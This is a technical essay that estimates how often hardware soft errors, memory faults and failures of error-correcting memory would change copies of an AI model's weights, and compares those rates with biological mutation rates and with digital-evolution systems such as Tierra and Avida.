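# Soft errors and silent data corruption as mutation rates for copies of AI systems

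## What would count as a mutation rate for a digital copy?

A soft error is a change in stored digital data that leaves the hardware undamaged. Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit, and a passing particle can disturb it enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. At ground level these particles are mostly neutrons, according to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025), which describes a test chip that searches its own memory for flips. A hard fault is lasting damage or a manufacturing defect, and it can cause errors repeatedly. Silent data corruption is wrong data or a wrong result that no hardware or software alarm catches.

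Engineers treat soft errors and silent data corruption as a reliability problem, but these errors can also be compared to biological mutations. Populations of living things evolve because offspring differ slightly from their parents and some of the differences last. Biologists measure the supply of new differences as a mutation rate. An AI system is data that can be copied many times, and hardware errors will make some of the copies differ from the original. Deliberate retraining changes a model far more, but hardware errors act on every copy whether or not anyone wants change, so it makes sense to ask how much of the change they cause. Answering that requires a rate that means the same thing for a file as for a genome.

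### What there is to copy

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and are the same on every machine that runs the model. As it runs, each instance of the model also builds up its own running state, which consists of the text in its context, intermediate results cached to avoid recomputing them, and any notes it saves.

An operator normally keeps a master copy of the weights, a verified file used to make and check new copies. To start a new server, software reads that file from storage, sends it over a network to the server's ordinary memory, and then loads it into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The weights may stay there for days while the server answers requests. One loaded set of weights usually serves many instances at once, so a bit flip in the loaded weights reaches every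 instance on that server, while a flip in one instance's running state reaches only that instance.

A convenient reference model for worked examples has one trillion parameters (weights) at 8 bits each, for a total of 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte.

### Three exposures

A bit can go wrong while stored in memory or on a disk. The natural rate for these errors is errors per bit-hour, because they increase in proportion to both the number of bits and the time. If a bit goes wrong in transit, the rate is errors per bit moved, however long the journey takes. A processor can also read correct inputs and produce a wrong output, and the rate for that is errors per operation. Protecting memory does not prevent these computation errors. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, noted in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) that error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair small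 errors, does not cover all the paths that data take inside data-centre processors.

One of the earliest experiments with evolving software used the same division. *Mutation* (Ray, 1995) describes the errors deliberately built into Tierra, a block of memory in which small programs copy themselves and compete. The system flipped random bits anywhere in memory at a background rate of about one per 10,000 instructions executed, which Ray compared to the effect of cosmic rays. It flipped bits more often during copying, about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions moved. It also executed instructions imperfectly, so that an instruction to add one would sometimes add two, or nothing. Ray found that once the community of programs had reached a certain complexity, evolution could continue without any of these errors, because parasitic programs generated variation themselves by copying so sloppily that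 they shuffled pieces of code between their neighbours.

### Units

Chip makers state error rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Intel's *SEU Mitigation User Guide* (2024) gives the example of a design with 5,000 FIT, which fails on average once in 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. Because the upsets are independent, FIT values add, so ten such chips together have 50,000 FIT.

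For memory the usual figure is FIT per megabit. Converting it takes one line:

1 FIT per megabit = 1 error ÷ (10⁹ hours × 10⁶ bits) = 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit-hour.

(Counting a megabit as 2²⁰ bits would make this about 5 per cent smaller, a negligible difference here.) At that rate the reference model would have 8 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.008 flips an hour, or one flip in about five days. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) cites an older average of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² upsets per bit-hour across several computers, which converts to 1,500 FIT per megabit, or 12 flips an hour in a terabyte.

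Such figures are raw rates, meaning how often errors occur before any protection acts. Only the residual rate, meaning how often errors remain unnoticed after protection has acted, can serve as a mutation rate. The two rates can differ greatly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* mentions an estimate of 50,000 FIT for one kind of unprotected on-chip memory and a recommendation to use ECC because it cuts the rate a thousandfold.

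### Errors per copy

Write L for the number of bits in a copy and μ for the probability that any one of them ends up changed and unrepaired. The expected number of changes in the whole copy is then

U = L × μ.

For a digital copy, μ has to include errors from both moving and storing the data. If the copy is moved k times and then sits in memory for t hours, U = L × (k × μ_move + t × μ_store). Errors in computation do not enter the formula for weights, because running a model only reads its weights. They do count for running state, which the processor writes constantly, and for training, which computes new weights.

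Each bit survives copying with probability 1 − μ, so all L bits survive with probability (1 − μ)ᴸ. Ofria and Adami, in *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, call this probability fidelity and compute it for Avida, a successor to Tierra in which short programs replicate with random copying errors. Their runs began with programs of 20 instructions and used an error probability of 0.0075 per instruction copied, which gives 0.9925²⁰, or 86 per cent perfect copies. Fidelity can also be written as e raised to L × ln(1 − μ). When μ is small, ln(1 − μ) is very nearly −μ, so fidelity is close to e⁻ᵁ, where U = μL. For Avida, U is 0.15 and e⁻⁰·¹⁵ is again 86 per cent. *Evolutionary safety of lethal mutagenesis driven by antiviral treatment* uses the same approximation for virus genomes. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012), in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, get the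 same exponential by assuming that the number of new mutations per birth follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events.

U includes the many changes that have no effect. Ofria and Adami therefore define neutrality, ν, as the share of single changes that leave an organism's fitness unchanged. Replacing μ with μ × (1 − ν) gives the chance that a copy is identical or equivalent, roughly e to the power −U(1 − ν). The value of ν for a neural network's weights has to be measured, and it may be quite different from the value for a 20-line program.

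The formula e⁻ᵁ depends mainly on errors being independent. Intel can assume this for particle strikes, which follow a Poisson distribution. Error rates can also vary from place to place, because their sum can be used as U. But independence fails when one cause produces many errors. A single particle can upset several neighbouring cells, and according to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns*, these multiple-cell upsets may defeat ECC. Yet the usual reliability estimates assume one flip per strike, a shortcoming according to *Neutron induced strike*.

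Hard faults produce much bigger clusters of errors. A large field study of memory published by Schroeder and colleagues in 2009, as reported in the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device-hours per megabit, mostly from hard faults, with a little over 8 per cent of memory modules affected in a year. At the lower rate, a one-gigabyte module, an ordinary size at the time, would average about 1,750 errors a year. If the errors had been independent, practically every module would have had at least one, but more than nine in ten had none.

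If the clusters themselves arrive independently, with m errors per cluster on average, the corrected chance of a perfect copy is e to the power −U/m. Suppose U is 10 and errors come a thousand at a time. The plain formula predicts one perfect copy in about 22,000, while the corrected one predicts 99 in 100, with the remaining copy badly damaged. An average error rate taken from a fleet of machines can therefore overstate how many copies differ from the original and understate how much the differing ones have changed.

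### Rates in living things

The biological figures come in the same form, genome length times rate per base.

| Organism | Bases in genome | Changes per base | U | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lytic RNA viruses | about 10⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 1 | 37% |
| Phage M13 (a DNA virus) | 6.4 × 10³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0048 | 99.5% |
| *E. coli*, from marker genes | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0037 | 99.6% |
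| *E. coli*, from whole-genome sequencing | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0010 | 99.9% |
| Humans, single-base changes only | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 70 | effectively none |

The RNA virus row comes from *Rates of spontaneous mutation* (1998), and the M13 row and the first *E. coli* row come from *Avoiding Dangerous Missense* (Drake, 2009). All these rates are per replication or per generation, and a human generation contains many rounds of cell division. *Rates of spontaneous mutation* found that the rates of higher organisms, counted per cell division and only over the part of the genome where changes matter, were indistinguishable from those of microbes.

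*A constant rate of spontaneous mutation in DNA-based microbes* (1991), by the geneticist John Drake, compared viruses, a bacterium, a yeast and a mould whose genomes differed about 6,500-fold in length. Their mutation rates per base differed about 16,000-fold, but their rates per genome stayed within a factor of about 2.5 around a mean of 0.0033 per replication, which is the source of the familiar figure of roughly 0.003. Sequencing has since given lower rates for *E. coli*. *Rate and molecular spectrum of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium Escherichia coli* (Lee, Popodi and colleagues, 2012) found about 0.001 per genome per generation. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, quotes the paper's remark that this result is about threefold below Drake's. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reported a still lower rate, 8.9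 × 10⁻¹¹ per base. So 0.003 is accurate to within a factor of several.

For humans, *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism* multiplies a rate of 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ per base by 6.4 billion bases to get the 70 single-base changes in the table, and adds about 6 small insertions and deletions. *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues, 2025) covers the repetitive stretches that earlier methods skipped and puts the total at 98 to 206 new mutations per child.

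Living cells have raw and residual rates too. Drake breaks the *E. coli* figure into three factors. The copying enzyme inserts a wrong base at a rate of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ per base, or some 41 errors per copy of the genome. Proofreading misses about 1.7 per cent of these, leaving 0.7, and a later repair system misses about 0.5 per cent of those, leaving 0.0035. Dettman, Sztepanacz and Kassen (2016), in *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that this species mutated more than a hundred times faster without the later repair system.

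Why cells stop there is unsettled. Drake favours a balance between the harm that mutations do and the burden of preventing more of them. He supports this with two heat-loving microbes, in which the average mutation should do more damage. Their genomic rates are about five times lower, though the samples are small. *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* suggests instead that selection stops improving accuracy once the next gain is smaller than the random noise in who survives. Neither limit applies to a computer. In Avida an experimenter can set the mutation rate to zero, and *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) contrasts this with natural replicators, none of which copies without error. Real hardware never quite reaches zero, but its operators can choose how much protection to pay for.

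Each DNA base is one of four letters and carries two bits, so the reference model's 8 × 10¹² bits are equivalent to four trillion bases, or over 600 human genomes. At the *E. coli* mutation rate measured by sequencing, each copy of the model would pick up about 880 changes. To match Drake's 0.0033 mutations per copy, the residual rate would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit.

### Which changes last

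A mutation matters to evolution only if descendants receive it. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* explains that in animals, only changes in the germ cells can pass to the next generation. Mutations that arise after conception may be present in only some of the body's cells, and they are passed on less often. Porubsky and colleagues found that 64.5 per cent of them reached the next generation, compared with 97.2 per cent of single-base mutations inherited from the parents' germ cells. Cells also make errors when they transcribe genes and build proteins, but those errors disappear with the molecules.

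Whether later copies of an AI system inherit an error depends on where the error is and what those copies are made from. A change in the master copy passes to every copy made from it afterwards, unless someone detects it with a checksum, a short number computed from the file and compared later. A bit flip in one server's loaded weights lasts until the server reloads them. It can affect many runs, but later copies inherit it only if somebody copies the weights out of that server's memory. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) covers a smaller-scale case, in which a chip reuses stored data over many runs and a flip persists until the next reload. The paper multiplies the ordinary failure rate by the number of runs affected. An error in running state ends with its instance, unless the instance has written it into saved notes that later instances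 read. A wrong result from a processor is equally short-lived when the model is only answering questions, but during training it can end up in the weights.

Whether inherited errors accumulate depends on the pattern of copying. If each copy is made from the previous one, the expected number of changes after g generations is g × U, which at Drake's rate is about three after a thousand generations. If every copy is made from an intact master, the expected number per copy stays at U, however many copies are made. In Wylie and Shakhnovich's model of dividing cells, each birth puts the parent's own genome at risk. They observe that if a master copy survived each replication and nothing died of other causes, the population could never shrink, whatever the mutation rate.

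## How often do bits flip in memory?

The formula for U requires the rate at which stored bits change. Published rates for computer memory range from below 1 to 75,000 FIT per megabit, and much of that range comes from the difference between two causes of errors, particle strikes and memory defects. Particle strikes are rare and affect all machines about equally. Defects affect only a few memory modules, but one defective module can produce thousands of errors a year.

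### From a neutron to a flipped bit

Cosmic rays are mostly fast protons from outside the solar system. When one hits a nucleus high in the atmosphere, it knocks loose other particles, which hit more nuclei. Some of the neutrons from these showers reach the ground. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass electrons without disturbing them, and nearly all that reach a chip go through it without effect.

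Occasionally a neutron hits a nucleus inside the chip, usually silicon. The nucleus recoils or breaks apart, and the fragments are charged. As a fragment moves through the crystal, it knocks electrons loose and leaves positively charged gaps called holes. It creates one electron-hole pair for about every 3.6 electronvolts it deposits in the silicon. A fragment that deposits a million electronvolts therefore frees about 280,000 electrons, a charge of about 44 femtocoulombs (a femtocoulomb is 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs).

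Most of these electrons soon fall back into holes. But transistors contain junctions, thin regions whose built-in electric field pulls electrons and holes apart before they can recombine. If the track crosses a junction connected to a stored bit, the junction collects some of the charge, which shifts the voltage there. The bit flips if the collected charge reaches a threshold called the cell's critical charge; otherwise the cell recovers and keeps its value.

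SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, stores a bit in a small loop of transistors that keep one another switched on or off. When a particle strike disturbs the voltage, the loop supplies current that pushes it back towards its old value. If the voltage has already crossed the midpoint, the loop locks in the wrong value. In a modern SRAM cell, the critical charge, which is the smallest charge that flips the bit, can be as low as about a femtocoulomb.

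DRAM, the cheaper and much larger memory in separate chips, stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. A DRAM cell has no loop to help it recover, but its capacitor holds several times more charge than an SRAM cell, so a strike has to remove more to flip the bit. The charge also leaks, so the chip refreshes every cell many times a second by reading it and writing back the same value. If a strike has flipped the bit, refreshing preserves the wrong value. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights next to an AI accelerator's processor, consists of stacked DRAM chips.

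Shrinking a memory cell lowers the charge needed to flip it but also makes it a smaller target for particles. The second effect has mostly been larger, so per-bit soft-error rates in DRAM fell from one generation to the next, although systems as a whole became no more reliable because they held more memory. The decline may be ending for processor chips. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google proposal for data centres on satellites, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) note that the historical decline in sensitivity does not continue beyond the 5-nanometre generation. Soft-error rates also depend on the type and energy of the particle, the shielding and the operating voltage, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026).

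Alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in chip packaging can also flip bits. They are charged, so they free electrons directly. Manufacturers reduce these emissions by buying purer materials, but no practical amount of shielding in a server room stops fast neutrons.

### Altitude and beam tests

The air above a machine absorbs neutrons, so the rate of bit flips depends on where the machine is. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, uses New York City at sea level as its reference, where about 13 neutrons above 10 million electronvolts hit each square centimetre per hour. In JEDEC's formula, this number grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 131 grams less air above each square centimetre. Sea level has about 1,033 grams overhead and Denver, at 1,600 metres, has about 850, so Denver's neutron rate is e^(183/131), or about four, times New York's. An airliner at 10 kilometres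 has about 270 grams overhead and is exposed to over 300 times as many neutrons as New York. The Earth's magnetic field has a smaller effect, because it deflects more cosmic rays near the equator than near the poles.

Thirteen neutrons an hour is too few to test a chip in reasonable time, so engineers put chips in a particle beam. They count the errors and divide by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result, called the cross-section, is the area of an imaginary target that would cause an error whenever a particle hit it. Multiplying the cross-section by the reference neutron rate gives errors per hour at sea level.

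Google's satellite proposal includes a published radiation test of a current AI chip. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that low orbit exposes electronics mainly to energetic protons and alpha particles. It also rejects radiation-hardened chips for orbital AI because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary Trillium TPU, Google's AI accelerator, and its host server with a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons at a cyclotron in Davis, California. The beam covered the whole package, including the HBM stacks, and entered from below because the main heatsink blocked the top. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a working transformer model.

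Each hour at the lowest beam setting delivered about as many particles per square centimetre as 8,000 years of sea-level neutrons. The logic and on-chip SRAM were the most sensitive parts. They mainly produced silent data corruption in the transformer workloads, with one event per 14.4 to 20 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose), depending on the workload. HBM produced an uncorrectable error, which its error correction detects but cannot repair, about once per 44 rad, based on 203 events.

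Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, the team estimates a dose of about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit. At that dose, each chip would have roughly nine silent corruptions and three or four uncorrectable HBM errors a year. If a chip produced one answer per second, the silent corruptions would spoil about one answer in 3 million. The team considers that probably acceptable for answering requests but says the effect on training needs further study. Lasting damage was a smaller concern, because the first irregularities appeared in HBM at 2,000 rad and the chip needs to withstand only 750 rad over a five-year mission.

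The same measurements allow a rough estimate of the error rate at ground level. The HBM cross-section was about 3 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres per chip. Multiplying that by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ uncorrectable errors an hour, or about 40 FIT, which is one error per chip in nearly 3,000 years. Protons and neutrons at these energies upset chips through similar nuclear collisions, but the beam's energies do not match those of atmospheric neutrons, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low. It also excludes the single-bit flips that error correction repairs. The HBM firmware reports those only when their number passes a threshold set by the vendor, so the team could not count them reliably.

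Beam tests measure how working chips respond to particles, so their results don't cover chips that are faulty to begin with.

### What Google's servers recorded

Servers with ECC routinely log memory errors, because the hardware that repairs a flipped bit also counts the repair. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) used those counts for the first large study of DRAM in working machines. It covered most of Google's fleet from January 2006 to June 2008, including six hardware platforms and mostly one-, two- and four-gigabyte memory modules. Software collected the counts from each server every ten minutes.

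In a year, 32 per cent of machines had at least one corrected error. Modules averaged 3,751 errors a year, and averages of this size correspond to 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per megabit. Earlier laboratory work had put the rate at 200 to 5,000 FIT per megabit, and *Neutron induced strike* cites an average of 1,500, which is within that range. A smaller field study by Li and colleagues, covering up to 300 machines for three to seven months, had found less than 1 FIT per megabit.

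Even among the modules with errors, the worst fifth accounted for over 94 per cent of the total, according to the journal version of *DRAM Errors in the Wild*. In a year, 8.2 per cent of modules had errors, so a group of 1,000 would include about 82 such modules, and 16 of those would produce nearly all of the group's 3.75 million errors.

Even among modules with errors, the median was only 64 errors a year. Schroeder and colleagues convert the medians for different platforms into 778 to 25,000 FIT per megabit, but the upper end looks too high. Their discussion gives the medians as 15 to 167 errors a month, while their table and the journal version give the same numbers per year. For a one-gigabyte module, the yearly figures work out to about 200 to 2,300 FIT per megabit.

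The counters did not distinguish soft errors from hard ones, but two patterns suggest defects. First, a module that logged one error was 13 to 228 times more likely than an error-free module to log another in the same month. Independent particle strikes would not cluster like that. Second, machines that used scrubbing logged more errors when they were busier. In scrubbing, hardware reads through memory while it is idle and corrects the single-bit errors stored there, which took about 45 minutes per gigabyte on Google's machines. A scrubber should find nearly all soft errors however busy the machine is. A defective cell would explain the extra errors, because it can fail again each time software uses it.

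Temperature affected error rates less than laboratory tests had suggested. They at least doubled with a 20°C rise, but the effect disappeared among equally busy machines.

### Faults and errors

Later studies mostly confirmed the imbalance. Across Facebook's entire fleet, over fourteen months and billions of device-days, errors per machine again followed a power law, with a few machines having most of the errors. A 2012 study of 20,000 Google servers, two IBM Blue Gene supercomputers and a Canadian research cluster also found that hard errors were common. According to StorageMojo's summary of that study, *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012), a memory location can become error-prone without being permanently stuck, so the distinction between soft and hard errors is not sharp.

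Researchers then began to count faults separately from errors. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a weak cell or a broken row, and a single fault can produce one error or a hundred thousand. The distinction also matters for copies of a model, because a stuck cell that triggers 10,000 corrections in a year still puts only one bit of whatever the memory holds at risk.

Sridharan and Liberty, at the chip maker AMD, followed a large computing cluster for 11 months and used its memory scrubber to put a limit on the rate of transient faults, which are one-off disturbances that leave no damage. After a transient fault, the scrubber corrects the error and it does not return, whereas a permanent fault shows up again on later passes. Sridharan and Liberty found that permanent faults outnumbered transient ones, though by less than earlier studies had suggested.

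Counting faults rather than errors may also explain why studies disagree about whether memory gets worse with age. At Google, corrected errors became more frequent after modules had been in service for 10 to 18 months. Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues analysed fault rates in a production system over its five-year life and found no sign of ageing. Both findings can be true if new faults appear at a steady rate while modules with old faults keep producing errors.

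The newest detailed fault rates cited here are for DDR4, the generation of server memory before today's DDR5. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) corrected an earlier paper whose software had misread some error addresses and misclassified single-bit faults as larger ones. The corrected rates are 72 FIT per chip for one vendor and 96 for another. About 77 per cent of the faults affected a single bit.

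They classed 39 per cent of the first vendor's faults and 28 per cent of the second's as probably transient. Both vendors therefore had 27 or 28 transient faults per billion chip-hours, and recurring faults accounted for the difference between them. If the chips held 8 gigabits each, a common DDR4 size, the transient rate was about 0.003 FIT per megabit. If they held 16 gigabits, it was half that.

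### Memory without error correction

All these counts come from machines with ECC, so they leave out errors that ECC misses. Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues (*Unprotected Computing*, 2016) studied a cluster with no ECC on its memory. Without ECC to report corrected errors, software has to write known values to memory and check whether they change.

The cluster had about 1,000 nodes with low-power memory, and the study ran for over a year. *Unprotected Computing* describes millions of logged events that came down to thousands of errors, so here too most of the raw log was repeated reports of the same problems. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues, 2026) mentions many double flips, in which two bits changed at once. It describes the protection as switched off, while the study's own summary describes memory that lacked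 it. Either way, the results show which errors occur before any correction. But they come from one prototype-sized cluster with low-power chips, so the rate may not carry over to servers.

### High-bandwidth memory and DDR5

The weights of a running model are mostly stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An analysis of two years of error logs from nineteen data centres found that most conclusions about ordinary DRAM do not apply directly to HBM, because stacking the chips creates new ways to fail. Gu, Gu and colleagues examined more than 80,000 HBM devices in systems that train large AI models. The errors often came in sudden bursts, so a device's past errors were of little use for predicting its next failure. Uncorrectable errors also tended to cluster within a bank, one of the blocks into which a memory chip is divided.

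*Story of Two GPUs*, a 2025 study of the Delta supercomputer, shows how much memory error rates depend on which errors researchers count. The logs of Delta's A100 and H100 accelerators held 63,253 errors. Three kinds of serious memory event together occurred once in 26,093 node-hours, which would make the memory about 30 times more reliable than the rest of the accelerator hardware. That comparison excludes uncontained memory errors, which made up 61 per cent of the logged errors and occurred once in 109 node-hours. Including them would make memory errors about 240 times more frequent.

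HBM problems caused 72 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, according to Meta's log, which Tremodeux and colleagues reproduce. That is one per 288,000 GPU-hours, or about 3,500 FIT per GPU. The Google beam test suggests only about 40 FIT per chip from sea-level neutrons. The chips differ and the figure of 40 is rough, but a gap of nearly a hundredfold suggests that faulty memory caused most of the HBM interruptions and neutrons very few.

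The main published finding on DDR5 is that most errors stay within a small region of the chip and touch up to 16 bits per access, according to recent measurements summarised in *Cerberus* (2026). Raw rates are also becoming harder to observe. Beigi and colleagues found more single-bit faults per chip in DDR4 than earlier work had found in DDR3, and they note that the industry expected this as cells shrank. DDR5 chips therefore correct single-bit errors internally, so the server's counters miss many of the flips that the older studies would have recorded.

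### Flips on ordinary devices

Phones, home computers and network equipment often have no ECC, and nobody collects their error logs. In 2011 the security researcher Artem Dinaburg found an indirect way, which he called bitsquatting, to observe their memory errors. A computer looking up a web address holds the name in memory as letters of eight bits each. One flipped bit can change a letter, so that a request for microsoft.com goes to microsmft.com.

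Dinaburg registered about thirty domain names that each differed from a popular one by a single bit. In about seven months, he logged some 52,000 requests to them from nearly 13,000 internet addresses. Typing mistakes can't easily explain these requests, because many of the popular names belonged to servers that web pages contact automatically, and hardly anyone types those names.

The experiment shows that memory errors on ordinary devices have effects outside those devices often enough to notice. It doesn't give a FIT rate, because nobody knows how many devices held the names, or for how long. The number of requests also doesn't equal the number of flips, since a single flip in a page that a busy server keeps in memory could send many visitors to the wrong address.

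### Why the published rates disagree

Google's figures give a much lower error rate if we count the modules that had any error instead of counting every error. Suppose independent soft errors had hit every affected module. If 8.2 per cent of modules had at least one error in a year, the average would be 0.086 errors per module (minus the natural logarithm of 0.918), or 1.2 FIT per megabit on a one-gigabyte module. On the scrubbed platforms, about 3 per cent of modules had errors, which gives about 0.4 FIT per megabit, or less for larger modules.

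These figures are upper limits for soft errors, since many of the affected modules clearly had defects. They agree with the rate below 1 that Li and colleagues found, even though the average over the same Google modules was at least 25,000. The older laboratory range of 200 to 5,000 is harder to reconcile with them, but it applies to earlier chips, and per-bit soft-error rates have since fallen.

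Applied to the reference model of 8 × 10¹² bits, the rates give very different results.

| FIT per megabit | What it describes | Flips in the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Low end of Google's fleet average, 2006 to 2008, defects included | 200 an hour |
| 1 | Approximate upper limit for soft errors in the same fleet | 6 in 30 days |
| 0.003 | Transient faults in DDR4, assuming 8-gigabit chips | 1 in four to five years |

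The lower two rows describe a typical healthy machine. One FIT per megabit is a cautious figure for it, and the DDR4 data suggest a rate several hundred times lower at those servers' altitudes. Almost no machine has the average rate in the top row, which combines a large majority of modules with no errors and a few that fail constantly. That rate also counts repeated failures of the same cell as separate flips.

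All three rows give raw rates for ordinary server memory. The HBM studies report bursts and interruptions, which aren't enough to calculate a soft-error rate per bit, so the DDR4 figure is only a stand-in for weights loaded on an accelerator.

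## How much does error-correcting memory remove?

Error-correcting memory repairs practically every flip that a particle strike causes in server memory. The errors it doesn't correct come mostly from defective hardware. The system detects most of these and stops the program, so only the few it misses can leave a working copy with changed data.

### Locating a flipped bit

The codes in today's memory descend from one that the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950. A small version protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7, and put the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and the data in the rest. Each check bit takes whichever value makes the number of 1s in its group even:

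- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data bits 1011 go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold two 1s, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so check bit 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two 1s, so check bit 4 is 0. The stored word is 0110011.

If position 5 flips, the word becomes 0110111. When the memory controller reads the word, it counts the 1s in each group. Groups 1 and 4 now have three each, so those checks fail, while group 2 has four and passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 1 + 4, gives 5, the position of the flipped bit, and the controller flips it back. This works because each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to its own. Engineers call the pattern of failed checks the syndrome.

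This code fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the word becomes 0110101. Checks 1 and 2 fail, and 1 + 2 = 3, so the controller flips position 3, which was correct. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, and the controller treats the read as a successful repair. Engineers call this a miscorrection. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) explains that the circuit computes the syndrome in the same way however many bits are wrong, on the assumption that errors it cannot repair are rare.

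### The 72-bit word

Server memory has long used a larger version, with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. Seven check bits can produce 128 syndromes, enough to identify any of 71 positions and leave one for a clean word. The eighth check bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even, so a single flip makes it odd. Two flips leave it even but cause some of the other checks to fail, and the controller then reports an uncorrectable error instead of attempting a repair. This arrangement, called SEC-DED (single-error correction, double-error detection), requires 12.5 per cent more memory.

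Three flips make the total odd again, so the word looks as if only one bit had flipped. Of the 128 syndromes possible with an odd total, 72 point to a bit in the word, so about 56 per cent of triple flips should end in a miscorrection. The rest should raise an alarm.

### How often independent flips coincide

The code can repair only one flipped bit per word, so it can't correct a word if a second bit flips before the first is repaired. Reading a word gives the processor a corrected value, but the wrong bit can stay in memory until scrubbing repairs it.

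Let λ be the flip rate per bit-hour and T the number of hours between scrubs. A given bit flips during one interval with probability λT, and a given pair of bits both flip with probability (λT)². A 72-bit word contains C(72,2) = 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 pairs, so

P(two flips in one word) ≈ 2,556 × (λT)².

At 1 FIT per megabit, λ is 10⁻¹⁵ flips per bit per hour. With daily scrubbing, λT is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the probability of a double flip is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ per word per day. The reference model fills 125 billion words, which gives about 2 × 10⁻¹³ double flips a day, or roughly one every 15 billion years. The same model has about 0.2 single flips a day, so ECC would fail to repair about one flip in a trillion.

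Error-correcting memory would still detect those double flips. A silent change needs at least three flips in one word, which by the same reasoning would happen about 10⁻²⁵ times a day.

The result doesn't depend much on the scrubbing schedule. The probability of a double flip in one interval grows with T², but there are fewer intervals, so the daily rate grows only in proportion to T. Scrubbing once a month instead of once a day would make double flips 30 times more frequent, but they would still be negligibly rare. The flip rate matters more because the rate of double flips grows with its square.

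### Why the calculation fails

Measured rates of uncorrectable errors are much higher. *Story of Two GPUs*, which covers 11.7 million GPU-hours on the Delta supercomputer, reports one uncorrectable error per 8.5 million hours for each gigabyte of H100 memory. The reference model takes up a thousand gigabytes, so on those machines it would have about one uncorrectable error a year, roughly 15 billion times the calculated rate.

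A higher flip rate can't explain the gap. At 25,000 FIT per megabit, the low end of the average range for Google's fleet, two independent flips would still land in the same word only about once every 24 years.

What breaks the calculation is the assumption of independence. A broken row or a faulty driver circuit damages many neighbouring bits at once. (A single stuck cell is not enough. It uses up the one repair available to its word, but the chance that a particle then flips one of the other 71 bits within a day is only 71 × 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹².)

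*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this dependence in logs from three supercomputers with 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation. On the largest, Perlmutter, 344 of 7,604 GPUs had single-bit errors and 35 had double-bit errors. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, we would expect one or two GPUs to have had both, but 29 did. Errors also came in bursts. On Delta, another of the three, about two-thirds of the single-bit errors logged in more than a year occurred on one day in August 2023.

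Particle strikes seem to cause few of the memory errors that ECC cannot repair. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which El-Sayed and Schroeder found no association between uncorrected memory errors and the intensity of cosmic rays. Surprised by this, they suggested that cosmic rays do corrupt memory, but usually in ways that ECC repairs.

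### Codes for larger faults

A common type of server module spreads each 72-bit word over 18 chips, with four bits on each. A failed chip can damage four bits of every word, which is more than SEC-DED can repair. Chip-level correction, often sold under the name Chipkill, handles this by treating all the bits from one chip as a single symbol. It commonly uses Reed–Solomon codes. A Reed–Solomon code with n symbols, of which k hold data, can repair up to (n − k)/2 damaged symbols, however many of their bits are wrong.

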